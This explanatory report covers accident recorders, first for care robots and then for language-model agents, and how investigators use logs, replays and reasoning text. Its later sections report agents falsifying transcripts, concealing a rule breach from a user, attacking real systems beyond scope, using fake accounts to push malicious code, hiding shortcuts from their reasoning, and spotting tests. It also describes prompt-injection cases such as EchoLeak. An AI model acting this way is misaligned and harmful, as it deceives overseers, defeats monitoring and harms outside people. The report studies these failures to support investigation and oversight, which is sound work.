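There is little evidence on what users and carers would accept. The UK survey by Pattinson and colleagues found widespread concern about privacy, but it asked about self-driving cars, which do not operate inside people's homes. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with social and ethical matters such as data protection. No published study seems to have asked care home residents, their relatives and their carers about an ethical black box. These groups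 could easily disagree, for example if a daughter who lives far away wants every possible record of her mother's fall but her mother does not want to live with a camera every day.

### Who would hold and interpret the log

Under the EU rules, the log stays with the manufacturer or provider unless an authority asks for it. The Tempe police likewise depended on Starship for the video. A company that chooses which files to hand over can mislead an investigator without falsifying anything, for example by supplying the video and leaving out the commands.

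An independent organisation could instead take custody of the sealed log and the manufacturer's list of decision codes after an accident. The manufacturer's engineers would still have to help interpret the log, but someone else should be able to check their explanation against it. For a small accident, this may cost more than the claim is worth, so many families would probably have to accept the company's interpretation of its own data.

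National authorities that enforce the Machinery Regulation will have some of an investigator's powers. They can evaluate a machine that appears dangerous, require its manufacturer to cooperate, and order repairs or a recall. They can act even if the machine meets every safety requirement. But their job is to decide whether the product is safe to sell. They do not have to explain a particular accident to the person it injured, and they must keep trade secrets confidential unless disclosure is in the public interest.

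### The missing investigation body

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no good answer to the question of whom people should call to investigate an accident with a social robot. The UK had national investigators for air accidents and for healthcare, but none for social robots. A care home could report an accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, or to the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces, but Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot. The only investigation agency known to have experience with self-driving cars was the US National Transportation Safety Board, which had investigated five accidents.

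They wanted such regulators to create specialist robot branches and, even more urgently, to start recording every accident and near miss. Until then, a family could only contact the manufacturer, so the paper recommends that every robot carry clear contact details. They hoped that responsible manufacturers would bring in outside experts and share what they learned, as airlines do, but a company that expects a lawsuit may be reluctant to do this.

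The project took its case to Parliament at the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics' round table on the recorder. Lord Holmes of Richmond chaired it, and Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chaired the parliamentary group on AI, spoke alongside Jirotka and Winfield. The think tank Policy Connect reports that they discussed transparency, a road map for policy and the first steps the government should take. It does not specify those steps or mention any promise to take them. All-party groups are informal and cannot make law, so the meeting could at most interest people who can.

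No country appears to have created an investigation body for social robots since then. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, but a care robot that fails to call an ambulance would be outside their remit.

The OECD's monitor collects robot injuries from press reports around the world, so it will leave out most near misses and many injuries in private homes. Under the Machinery Regulation, the Commission must consider known accidents and "close calls" when it decides which types of machine need stricter checks, and member states must supply data every five years. Five years is a long wait for a technology that changes every few months, and the data are meant for classifying products rather than explaining individual accidents.

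A new agency would probably have too little to do at first. An existing one could start with a small team, as Winfield and colleagues suggest, and borrow specialists from universities for serious cases. The Tempe accident would have been a good first case for such a team because it had caused an injury, the company had already handed over its video, and the main open question was who or what had put the robot into reverse.

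## Recorders for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service. It can delete a database or send money to the wrong person without moving anything in the physical world. Investigators then face much the same questions as after Rose's fall. Several teams have therefore proposed black boxes or flight recorders for agents, mostly in 2026.

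### How the idea reached software

The clearest link from robot recorders to agent recorders is work at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. For the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) searched the literature up to July 2022 and turned 274 sources into a set of reusable designs for AI systems. One of these is the "ethical blackbox", which records the actions of both the system and its operator. The catalogue cites RoboTIPS as a known use. The main example in the catalogue's entry is a self-driving car, but the description would fit almost any AI system.

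*A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (2023) describes a GPT-4 chatbot that advises scientists about AI risks and has a "black box recorder" that saves every conversation. Later that year, *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (2023) proposed a recorder for agents that saves the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model, the outside tools and the guardrails (filters that check what goes into and comes out of the other components). By then, the recorder's name no longer included the word "ethical". The recorder was still supposed to log its location, which is vital for a car but usually much less useful for a program in a data centre.

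Most of the recent designs borrow the image of the flight recorder from aviation and do not appear to draw on the robotics work. These include the "black-box recorder" described in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), the architecture that *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes but does not test, and *Agent Flight Recorder*. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) does cover robots, in fleets commanded by language models, but it models its record on transparency logs, which are public records that allow only additions.

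The agent designs do much more than the RoboTIPS recorder to protect the log from tampering, but none of these projects seems to have included anything like the RoboTIPS staged accidents.

### Matching the parts

| In a robot | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The user's instructions, retrieved documents and the results that tools return |
| Commands to the actuators | Tool calls, which are requests to outside programs with their arguments |
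| Actual motor positions | What the outside program did, such as the payment a bank made |
| Decision code | The model's output, which chooses a tool or gives an answer |
| Reason | Reasoning text, which the model writes while working towards an answer or action |
| Type, version and serial number | Model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), settings and permissions |
| Person or company responsible | The agent's owner |

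An agent is in some ways easier to record than a robot. Its inputs are already digital and often text, so the recorder can save each one exactly as the model receives it, instead of sampling every 2 seconds.

Many agents resend the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a recorder that saves every prompt in full stores the same text many times. If each of 200 steps adds 2 kilobytes, the task produces only 400 kilobytes of new text, but the saved prompts would take up about 40 megabytes. A recorder can avoid this by saving each piece of text once and listing which pieces made up each prompt. Even 40 megabytes is no more than the draft robot standard's uncompressed pictures would take up in 11 minutes.

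An agent is harder to identify than a robot. A robot's serial number refers to one machine, whereas an agent is a combination of parts that change separately. The company running the agent often rents the model from another company, which may change it without notice, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out. Someone else may update the tools or rewrite the system prompt. The recorder therefore has to save the version of every part at the start of each run, and it depends on the provider to report the model's version correctly.

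The owner can also be hard to find. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, an expiry date and only the permissions that purpose requires. This register would serve the same function as the "meta data" record in the draft robot standard. The paper cites a survey done for a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but treats the survey as rough. Such agents probably have no recorder.

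### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. It sends £4,200 to an account ending in 7731, but the company's supplier list gives an account ending in 0264. The log might look like this:

| Time | Log entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Run begins, with the model version, system prompt 14, and permission to pay up to £5,000 without approval | What was the agent, and what could it do? |
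| 09:00:01 | User's instruction: pay the March invoice from Harbour Print | What did someone ask it to do? |
| 09:00:04 | Tool call: search the mailbox for the invoice | Where did it look? |
| 09:00:05 | Tool result: full text of an email giving "new bank details", account ending 7731 | What information did it receive? |
| 09:00:09 | Reasoning text: the supplier has changed banks, so use the new account | What reason did the model give? |
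| 09:00:10 | Tool call: pay £4,200 to the account ending 7731 | What did it order? |
| 09:00:10 | Payment rule: amount below £5,000, allowed | Which safeguard checked the payment? |
| 09:00:12 | Tool result: bank confirms £4,200 sent to the account ending 7731 | What happened? |

The investigator can search the log for the wrong number and find where it first appeared, which here was the email. If it had first appeared in the user's instruction, the user would have made the mistake or passed on somebody else's. If it had first appeared in the payment request, the model would have miscopied the number or made it up. If the agent had requested a payment to 0264 but the bank had confirmed one to 7731, the fault would lie in the payment program or the bank.

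The log also shows that the safeguard was weak, because the payment rule checked the amount but not the change of account. A rule that held any payment to new bank details until a person had phoned the supplier would probably have prevented the loss, regardless of why the model acted as it did.

The log doesn't show whether the email was a fraud. Harbour Print may have changed banks, leaving the supplier list out of date, so the investigator still has to call the supplier. The investigator also has to check the reasoning text separately, since it may not be what led to the payment.

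### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides the most detailed list of data for investigators. It divides the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training or system prompt. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. The payment could involve all three: a system prompt that did not cover changed bank details, a misleading email, and a failure to compare the email with the supplier list.

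To tell these causes apart, investigators need more than the activity log. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting some information in every incident report and keeping the more sensitive or detailed material for investigators who ask:

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
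| System | Exact version, public documentation, and settings such as random seeds | Training and evaluation details, a history of changes and, in severe cases, access to the code or model |
| Tools | Their names, versions, functions and instructions | Each request and reply, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

The "other components" include the scaffolding, the ordinary software that assembles prompts, passes requests to tools and filters the results. If the scaffolding cut the end off a long email before the model read it, a log of the original email would be misleading about what the model saw. The state of a tool also matters. A shopping agent might order the wrong thing because the user left an item in the basket the day before.

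Ezell and colleagues apply the list to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories do not show whether the model misidentified the hidden instructions as the user's, or correctly identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. They argue that investigators would need the prompts, the reasoning text and the change history to diagnose the fault and check Microsoft's fix.

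Companies keep this material for different lengths of time. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Thirty days may be too short for the misdirected payment, which might come to light only when Harbour Print complained two months later that it hadn't been paid. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for riskier uses, including financial decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing by default for some customers. Such a customer could keep its own log, but then the only copy would belong to a company that might be at fault.

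Reasoning text is the most disputed item. Like Ezell and colleagues, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because it differs between models, can expose private data or trade secrets, and may be covered by a provider's contract that forbids customers to log it. Only the contract is a strong reason for keeping no record at all. The privacy problem calls for restricted access, which the same design already provides for other data by encrypting each event separately. However, the Singapore document goes too far in calling for logs of how retrieved information influenced decisions, because a recorder can show which documents the model received but not how much each one influenced it.

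Investigators also need to know what a log was never designed to contain. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for systems with several agents in which the company deploying the agents signs and publishes a profile before they start work. The profile lists the channels the recorder covers, the known channels it does not cover, and how long the company will keep the data. If payment records were missing, an investigator could use the profile to tell whether the company had lost them or had never promised to keep them. The draft robot standard would benefit from a similar profile.

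### A common format

Agents are closer than robots to having a common log format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines formats for monitoring software. It divides a trace, the ordered log of one task, into spans that each cover one operation, such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming a model-call span after the operation and the model. Other OpenTelemetry conventions provide field names for the system prompt, the agent's search queries and the documents it retrieves. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), the conventions also cover calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools.

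Unlike the draft robot standard, this one has users. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that commercial tracing tools and the big cloud providers had largely adopted it. But its status is still "Development", and the project has moved it to a separate repository. Software written for version 1.36 or earlier keeps using the old version until someone switches it, so two agents in the same company could produce logs with different field names.

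For an investigator, the optional fields are a bigger problem. OpenTelemetry makes it optional to log tool definitions, the text describing each tool to the model. If the payment tool's definition included "always use the most recent bank details", a log without it would omit an important cause. The project's example of retrieved documents records only an identifier and a relevance score for each, which would not help if someone had since deleted the email. *Agent Flight Recorder* saves a hash of each source, which can verify a surviving copy but not recover a lost one. A recorder meant for investigations should keep the text itself.

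A common format also doesn't stop someone from changing the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that offered cryptographic protection against tampering. He acknowledges that he develops a rival product and chose the criteria himself, but the finding is plausible because tools built for debugging had little reason to provide this protection.

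### Where the recorder sits

| Position | What it can record | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Prompts, outputs and the tool calls the program reports | Whatever the program does not report |
| At the tool interface | Tool calls and their results | Actions that bypass the interface |
| In the operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections | The purpose of an action, and events on other computers |
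| At the model provider | What the model received and returned | What the tools actually did |
| At the service that receives a request | Requests that reached it, such as a payment order | Everything else the agent did |

*Agent Flight Recorder* works at the tool interface. For each action, it saves what the model proposed, which safety rules checked it, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. It also saves the sources the agent consulted, the versions of its code, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task. Logging the proposed and executed actions separately is like logging a motor's commanded and actual positions. The two records would show, for example, if a payment program had changed the account number the model proposed.

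In tests on 10,000 artificial events, the recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. A tool call usually takes far longer than 48 microseconds. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was also sealing a batch of records and preparing to publish its hash on a blockchain. If one event occurred per second, batches of 100 would leave up to 100 seconds of records unprotected. Publishing those batches would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Batches of ten would cut the unprotected period to at most 10 seconds but raise the cost on the low-cost network to about $23.

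The team also compared ways of searching the log after a simulated prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. A text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the labelled fields returned only that entry. This is good evidence that labels save time, but weak evidence that they lead investigators to the correct cause, because the team planted the failures and wrote the questions.

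Its main weakness is incomplete coverage, since the design does not try to guarantee that every action reaches the recorder. A recorded action can also hide others. If an agent writes a script and then asks the terminal to run it, the tool interface records the command that started the script, but not necessarily the files the script deleted. *Agent-Warden* (2026) makes the same point about traces from inside the agent program, which can miss the actions of scripts and of any programs those scripts start.

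A recorder in the operating system can fill this gap. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the computer encrypts and decrypts them. It also logs new programs, opened files and network connections, including those of any program the agent starts. It then matches these events to the messages by looking for events that closely follow a model's reply or contain the same file name or command.

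Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, three times each with and without the recorder. The tasks took 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9% longer with it. In a separate demonstration, a project's instructions led an agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a file of user accounts to an outside server. The recorder reduced 521 events to 37 that covered the whole attack. Their claim that the matching can "definitively establish" which reply caused which action is too strong, because two events a fraction of a second apart may be unrelated. They also did not report how often the matches were wrong.

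### Coverage and replay

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric records the traffic between an agent, its model and its tools without changes to the agent's logic. It saves each run as a folder containing the model calls, the tool calls, the software environment and a signed seal. In ten test scenarios, it captured every expected model call and every tool call made through MCP, but only about 65% of the evidence required overall, because it did not yet record some types of event. Other projects should also report this percentage, since a recorder can capture every call it is designed to capture and still miss other required evidence.

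The folder also lets an investigator rerun the agent's program with the recorded replies in place of a live model. In the September evaluation, replaying the model's replies worked, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the software could not yet supply the recorded tool results. This gap could also be dangerous, because if a replay of the Harbour Print case reached the real payment service, it would send another £4,200. An October technical report on NovaFabric says that the replay can now supply recorded results for many tools and stops if the program departs from the record, but nobody has repeated the evaluation.

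If NovaFabric fails, the agent by default keeps running without a recorder. That is the right choice for a robot helping someone out of a chair, but usually not for an agent making a payment, because a supplier can wait an hour for its money. A sensible rule would let the agent read and draft without a working recorder, but block payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

When agents pass tasks to one another, the record must show which agent made each request and to whom. In Du and Chen's design, each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. If one agent had read the Harbour Print invoice and another had made the payment, the signed message between them would show which one introduced the wrong number. But the list of earlier messages is the agent's own account of why it acted, and the agent could leave a message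 out. Du and Chen also acknowledge that their record cannot show influence outside the recorded channel, such as one agent editing a file that another later reads.

In a design called Notarized Agents, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili summarises, outside services sign receipts for the calls they receive from an agent and publish the receipts in encrypted form for the agent's owner. A bank's receipt would be good evidence of a payment because it does not depend on the agent or the company that runs it. It would not show why the agent made the payment, so it is best used to check the main log.

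### Keeping the agent out of its own log

Winfield and his co-authors made the recorder passive so that it could not interfere with the robot. With a language-model agent, the greater danger is that the agent will tamper with the recorder. Unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, an agent with a terminal can rewrite the record of its actions if its account has permission to change the log.

An agent that can edit or delete log entries breaks the one-way rule, and the log is no longer independent evidence of what the agent did. Even read-only access is a risk, because instructions hidden in a logged email could reach the model again each time it reads the log.

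This has already happened in a limited way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A hash chain would not have caught entries that were already false when the recorder hashed them. *Who Can Say No?* rightly concludes that the system watching an agent, never the agent itself, should write the record. The log should still include the model's output and reasoning text, but as a record of what the model wrote, not of what it did.

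The recorder should run under an account the agent cannot use, preferably on another computer. It should save the command that the tool interface runs, not the agent's description of it, and send each entry elsewhere immediately. AgentSight runs outside the agent's program but on the same computer, so an agent that gained administrator rights could presumably switch it off.

Separating the two does not guarantee a true record. Brömme points out that a compromised logging program could discard the real message and seal a harmless one in its place. Comparing records made at different points in the system makes such a substitution harder to hide. If the tool interface logged a payment to 0264 and the bank's receipt showed 7731, the investigator would know that at least one record was wrong.

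Investigators may be tempted to have another language model read long traces, as AgentSight does, which exposes that model to any malicious instructions the agent encountered. Under HANSARD's rule, the system holding the evidence must never accept instructions from the material it has captured. No known method makes a language model follow such a rule every time, so an investigator should use the model's summary to find the important entries and then read those entries directly.

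## What an agent's record can and cannot explain

Unlike a record of wheel positions and sensor readings, the log of the misdirected payment includes the model's written explanation of why it used the new account. The log can prove only that the model wrote this explanation, though an investigator would naturally take it as the reason for the payment and may well be right.

### What makes reasoning text faithful

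Reasoning text is faithful if the considerations in it are the ones that led to the action, even if they are false. If the email about new bank details was fraudulent, the model was wrong that Harbour Print had changed banks, but its text was still faithful if it paid the new account for that reason. The text was unfaithful if the model would have paid whichever account number it had read last.

Researchers cannot read the real reason for a decision directly from a neural network, so they usually change something and check whether the model's explanation changes along with its behaviour. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a faithful explanation would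 have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures may be too pessimistic for an agent on a long task, because both models are old now and a model can follow a hint without working anything out in writing.

Anthropic tested a much longer task in September 2026, after several of its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that the systems it was attacking were simulated. Anthropic returned to the point just before the model committed to its plan, added evidence that the systems were real, and reran the task from there many times. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went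 ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%.

So "this is a simulation" was a poor explanation of what the model did, since it did much the same after largely giving up the claim. But the claim was still somewhat relevant. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never attacked by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

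Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Such reasoning can still be faithful, meaning that the log accurately records the bad argument that led to the model's decision.

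The company had made the mistake that investigators are most likely to make, which is to rely only on an agent's own account of what it believed. In July it reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

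### How training can hide a reason

A developer can make reasoning text less faithful by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by its reasoning text would have seen a big improvement, but part of it came from the model no longer writing about its shortcuts. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same effect on coding tasks. When the researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned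 to keep its intent out of the text and still cheated often. They advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on reasoning text.

Training may make a model's reasoning text misleading even when that text is never penalized directly. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to solve text puzzles while losing reward each time it used a certain word in its answer. (CoT is chain of thought, another name for reasoning text.) The penalty covered only the answer, but according to the note, such a penalty can also affect the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training ends up rewarding both.

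If training ever penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts, a log that mentions none is much weaker evidence that the model took none. The log itself would not show that the penalty existed, so investigators also need the developer's training history. Ezell and colleagues already want developers to keep training details for investigators. Those details should include whether any reward or penalty ever depended on the model's reasoning text.

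### Why investigators still need the text

Imperfect reasoning text can still be good evidence, especially when it contains something the agent had reason to leave out. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that broke an explicit rule after one of its tools returned something unexpected. In its reasoning, the agent recognised the rule and a safe way to comply, and discussed concealing the breach. Its answer to the user hid the breach, so an investigator who had only the conversation with the user might never have noticed it.

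Experimental evidence also supports trusting the reasoning text more on hard tasks. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, summarises a Google DeepMind paper by Emmons and colleagues that found reasoning text is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. An agent working for hours on a difficult problem probably needs it, at least for planning.

But a model needs the text to work out how to do something, and needs it much less to decide whether it should. That may be why the plans in Mythos 5's reasoning were a better guide to its actions than the justifications. For the Harbour Print payment, the text would be fairly strong evidence that the agent had read the email and meant to use the new account, but weaker evidence that it would have held back if it had doubted the email.

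### Replaying an agent's run

An investigator can test that doubt by replaying the recorded situation many times, sometimes with one thing changed, as with the learned robot controllers. Suppose the payment agent uses the wrong account in 92 of 100 reruns. If the investigator deletes the new bank details from the email, the agent uses the right account every time. If the investigator restores the details and adds a line to the email saying that nobody has confirmed them, the agent still uses the wrong account in 90. The email clearly affects which account the agent uses, but the model's confidence in the email apparently doesn't.

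A replay needs a more complete record than an ordinary reading of the log does:

| What the recorder must save | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | The next version may behave very differently |
| Everything the model received, including its instructions and tool descriptions | A missing line could be the one that mattered |
| Any summary that replaced earlier parts of the task | The model may have been working from the summary and no longer had the original |
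| Every tool result, in full and in order | Otherwise the investigator has to invent the replies |

The developer also has to keep the old model, as a robot's manufacturer does, because an accident replayed on the wrong version could look almost impossible. In one set of simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%.

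A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so many agent programs periodically replace the older material with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary contains a mistake, the agent will continue working from it. These summaries are easy to overlook, but a recorder that saved every event without them would give investigators a more accurate account of the past than the one the agent was using.

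Even with a perfect record, replaying a run can show only how often an outcome occurs, because the model chooses its words partly at random and the run that caused the harm was one of many possible runs. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an internal research model realised that it was attacking real systems and stopped. When Anthropic reran the incident, the model carried on attacking in most cases, so it may have stopped by chance, although a reader with only the log would conclude that the realisation made it stop.

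The starting point of a replay also affects the rate. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A model seems inclined to continue what it has just been doing, so a replay that begins in the middle of an attack will tend to show the attack continuing and is much less informative about why it began.

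### The UK institute's investigation

The fullest public example of such an investigation comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the investigation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

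In late July 2026 the institute was testing whether agents could obtain protected data from simulated networks. It had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

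According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered this from unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, not from the agent's log. Staff then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. Within about a week, staff were able to reconstruct from the logs what the agents had done, but not what the agent had understood. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the researchers as unsure when it had realised that its actions were real.

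The investigators had far better records than most victims of an agent would have. They had the full transcript, including the complete reasoning text, whereas many customers receive only a summary of the reasoning. They could also rerun the same model with its safeguards off. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, and the two sides compared findings as they went.

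### What the replays showed

Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They compacted its history into a summary, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the tool results. The edits added clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. The researchers varied the number of clarifications from 0 to 16, in steps of two, and ran the model 25 times for each number.

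With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

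These results show that the model could give the right answer about the maintainer and still attack, so mistaking the maintainer for part of the exercise cannot be the only reason it attacked. Five of the other six models in the main comparison showed the same gap between answer and action. But the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, they found clear evidence of the gap in only three models.

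The investigators also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep one. The team listed 15 types of invalid reason, all for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and saw no clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. They interpret this as "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depended partly on whether they would let it continue its task.

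That description of the text seems right. It is harder to tell whether the bad arguments caused the attack or merely accompanied it. The replays suggest that the attack did not depend on them very much, since many runs contained no such argument. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Anthropic's separate study of the same event, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). That judgement can be supported without the reasoning text, because the record of the agent's actions includes the fake accounts and misleading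 messages.

### What stayed unexplained

The investigation did not establish why Mythos 5 reasons in this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they lacked the information about training needed to check this. Even that information may not be enough, since Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the same bias after its own incidents and found no single root cause.

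The replays also do not explain why the agent chose this route, because they begin after it had done so. In its own summary, the agent had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet. The researchers replaced these with neutral wording in every experiment, which may be an important difference from the original run. The replays therefore show that the attack can continue without the misleading words, but not how much those words contributed in July.

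Some of the causes lay outside the model. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The staff had also seen no need to tell a model with alignment training to leave outsiders alone. The open internet connection was a cause under the counterfactual test, since the agent could not have reached the maintainer without it. Investigators could learn all this from the test's configuration and the people who ran it, without knowing the model's reasons.

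Both organisations found that newer Claude models attack much less often, but they disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognise when they are being tested. The newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the simulated scenarios.

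Replay has a serious problem when a model can tell that it is in a simulation. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because the model was too aware of being in one. In the separate simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A replay can measure what a model would have done in an accident only if the model responds as it would in the real situation. Recorded tool results can be reused at the start of a replay, but once the model takes an action that isn't in the record, somebody has to make up the result.

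Both investigators had a stake in the findings, since AISI had designed the faulty test and Anthropic had built the model. METR is to review the transcripts independently. This is closer to what proponents of the ethical black box had in mind, and it is possible only because AISI and Anthropic kept the records and agreed to share them.

### Finding the faulty step

AISI's researchers knew which run to examine, but finding the right run can be the hardest part. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for incidents like its own and missed a set of runs that turned out to have had internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AISI has rescanned around 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. People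 can't read that many transcripts, so other models have to do most of the reading.

Those models can be misled by the text they read. Anthropic tested new monitors that check an agent's reasoning after the event. The monitors caught the company's other main incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. It would be sensible to have one monitor judge the actions without seeing the reasoning, and a second compare the actions with the reasoning.

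Programs have also been poor at finding the exact step where a run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best automated results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on finding and classifying 841 errors that people had labelled in 148 traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

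Today's models would almost certainly do better, but both results are a reason to check a program's diagnosis against the trace. In October 2026, UK AISI released Transect, a tool to help evaluators do this. Neither study measured how accurate people are, because both treated human judgement as the correct answer.

The definition of a decisive step also assumes that the agent could have succeeded. If a task has no permitted solution, as AISI found with some of its own tasks, no correction to the agent's steps would have completed it within the rules. A program that searched such a trace for the faulty step would still pick one, and the investigator might never look at the instructions that made the task impossible.
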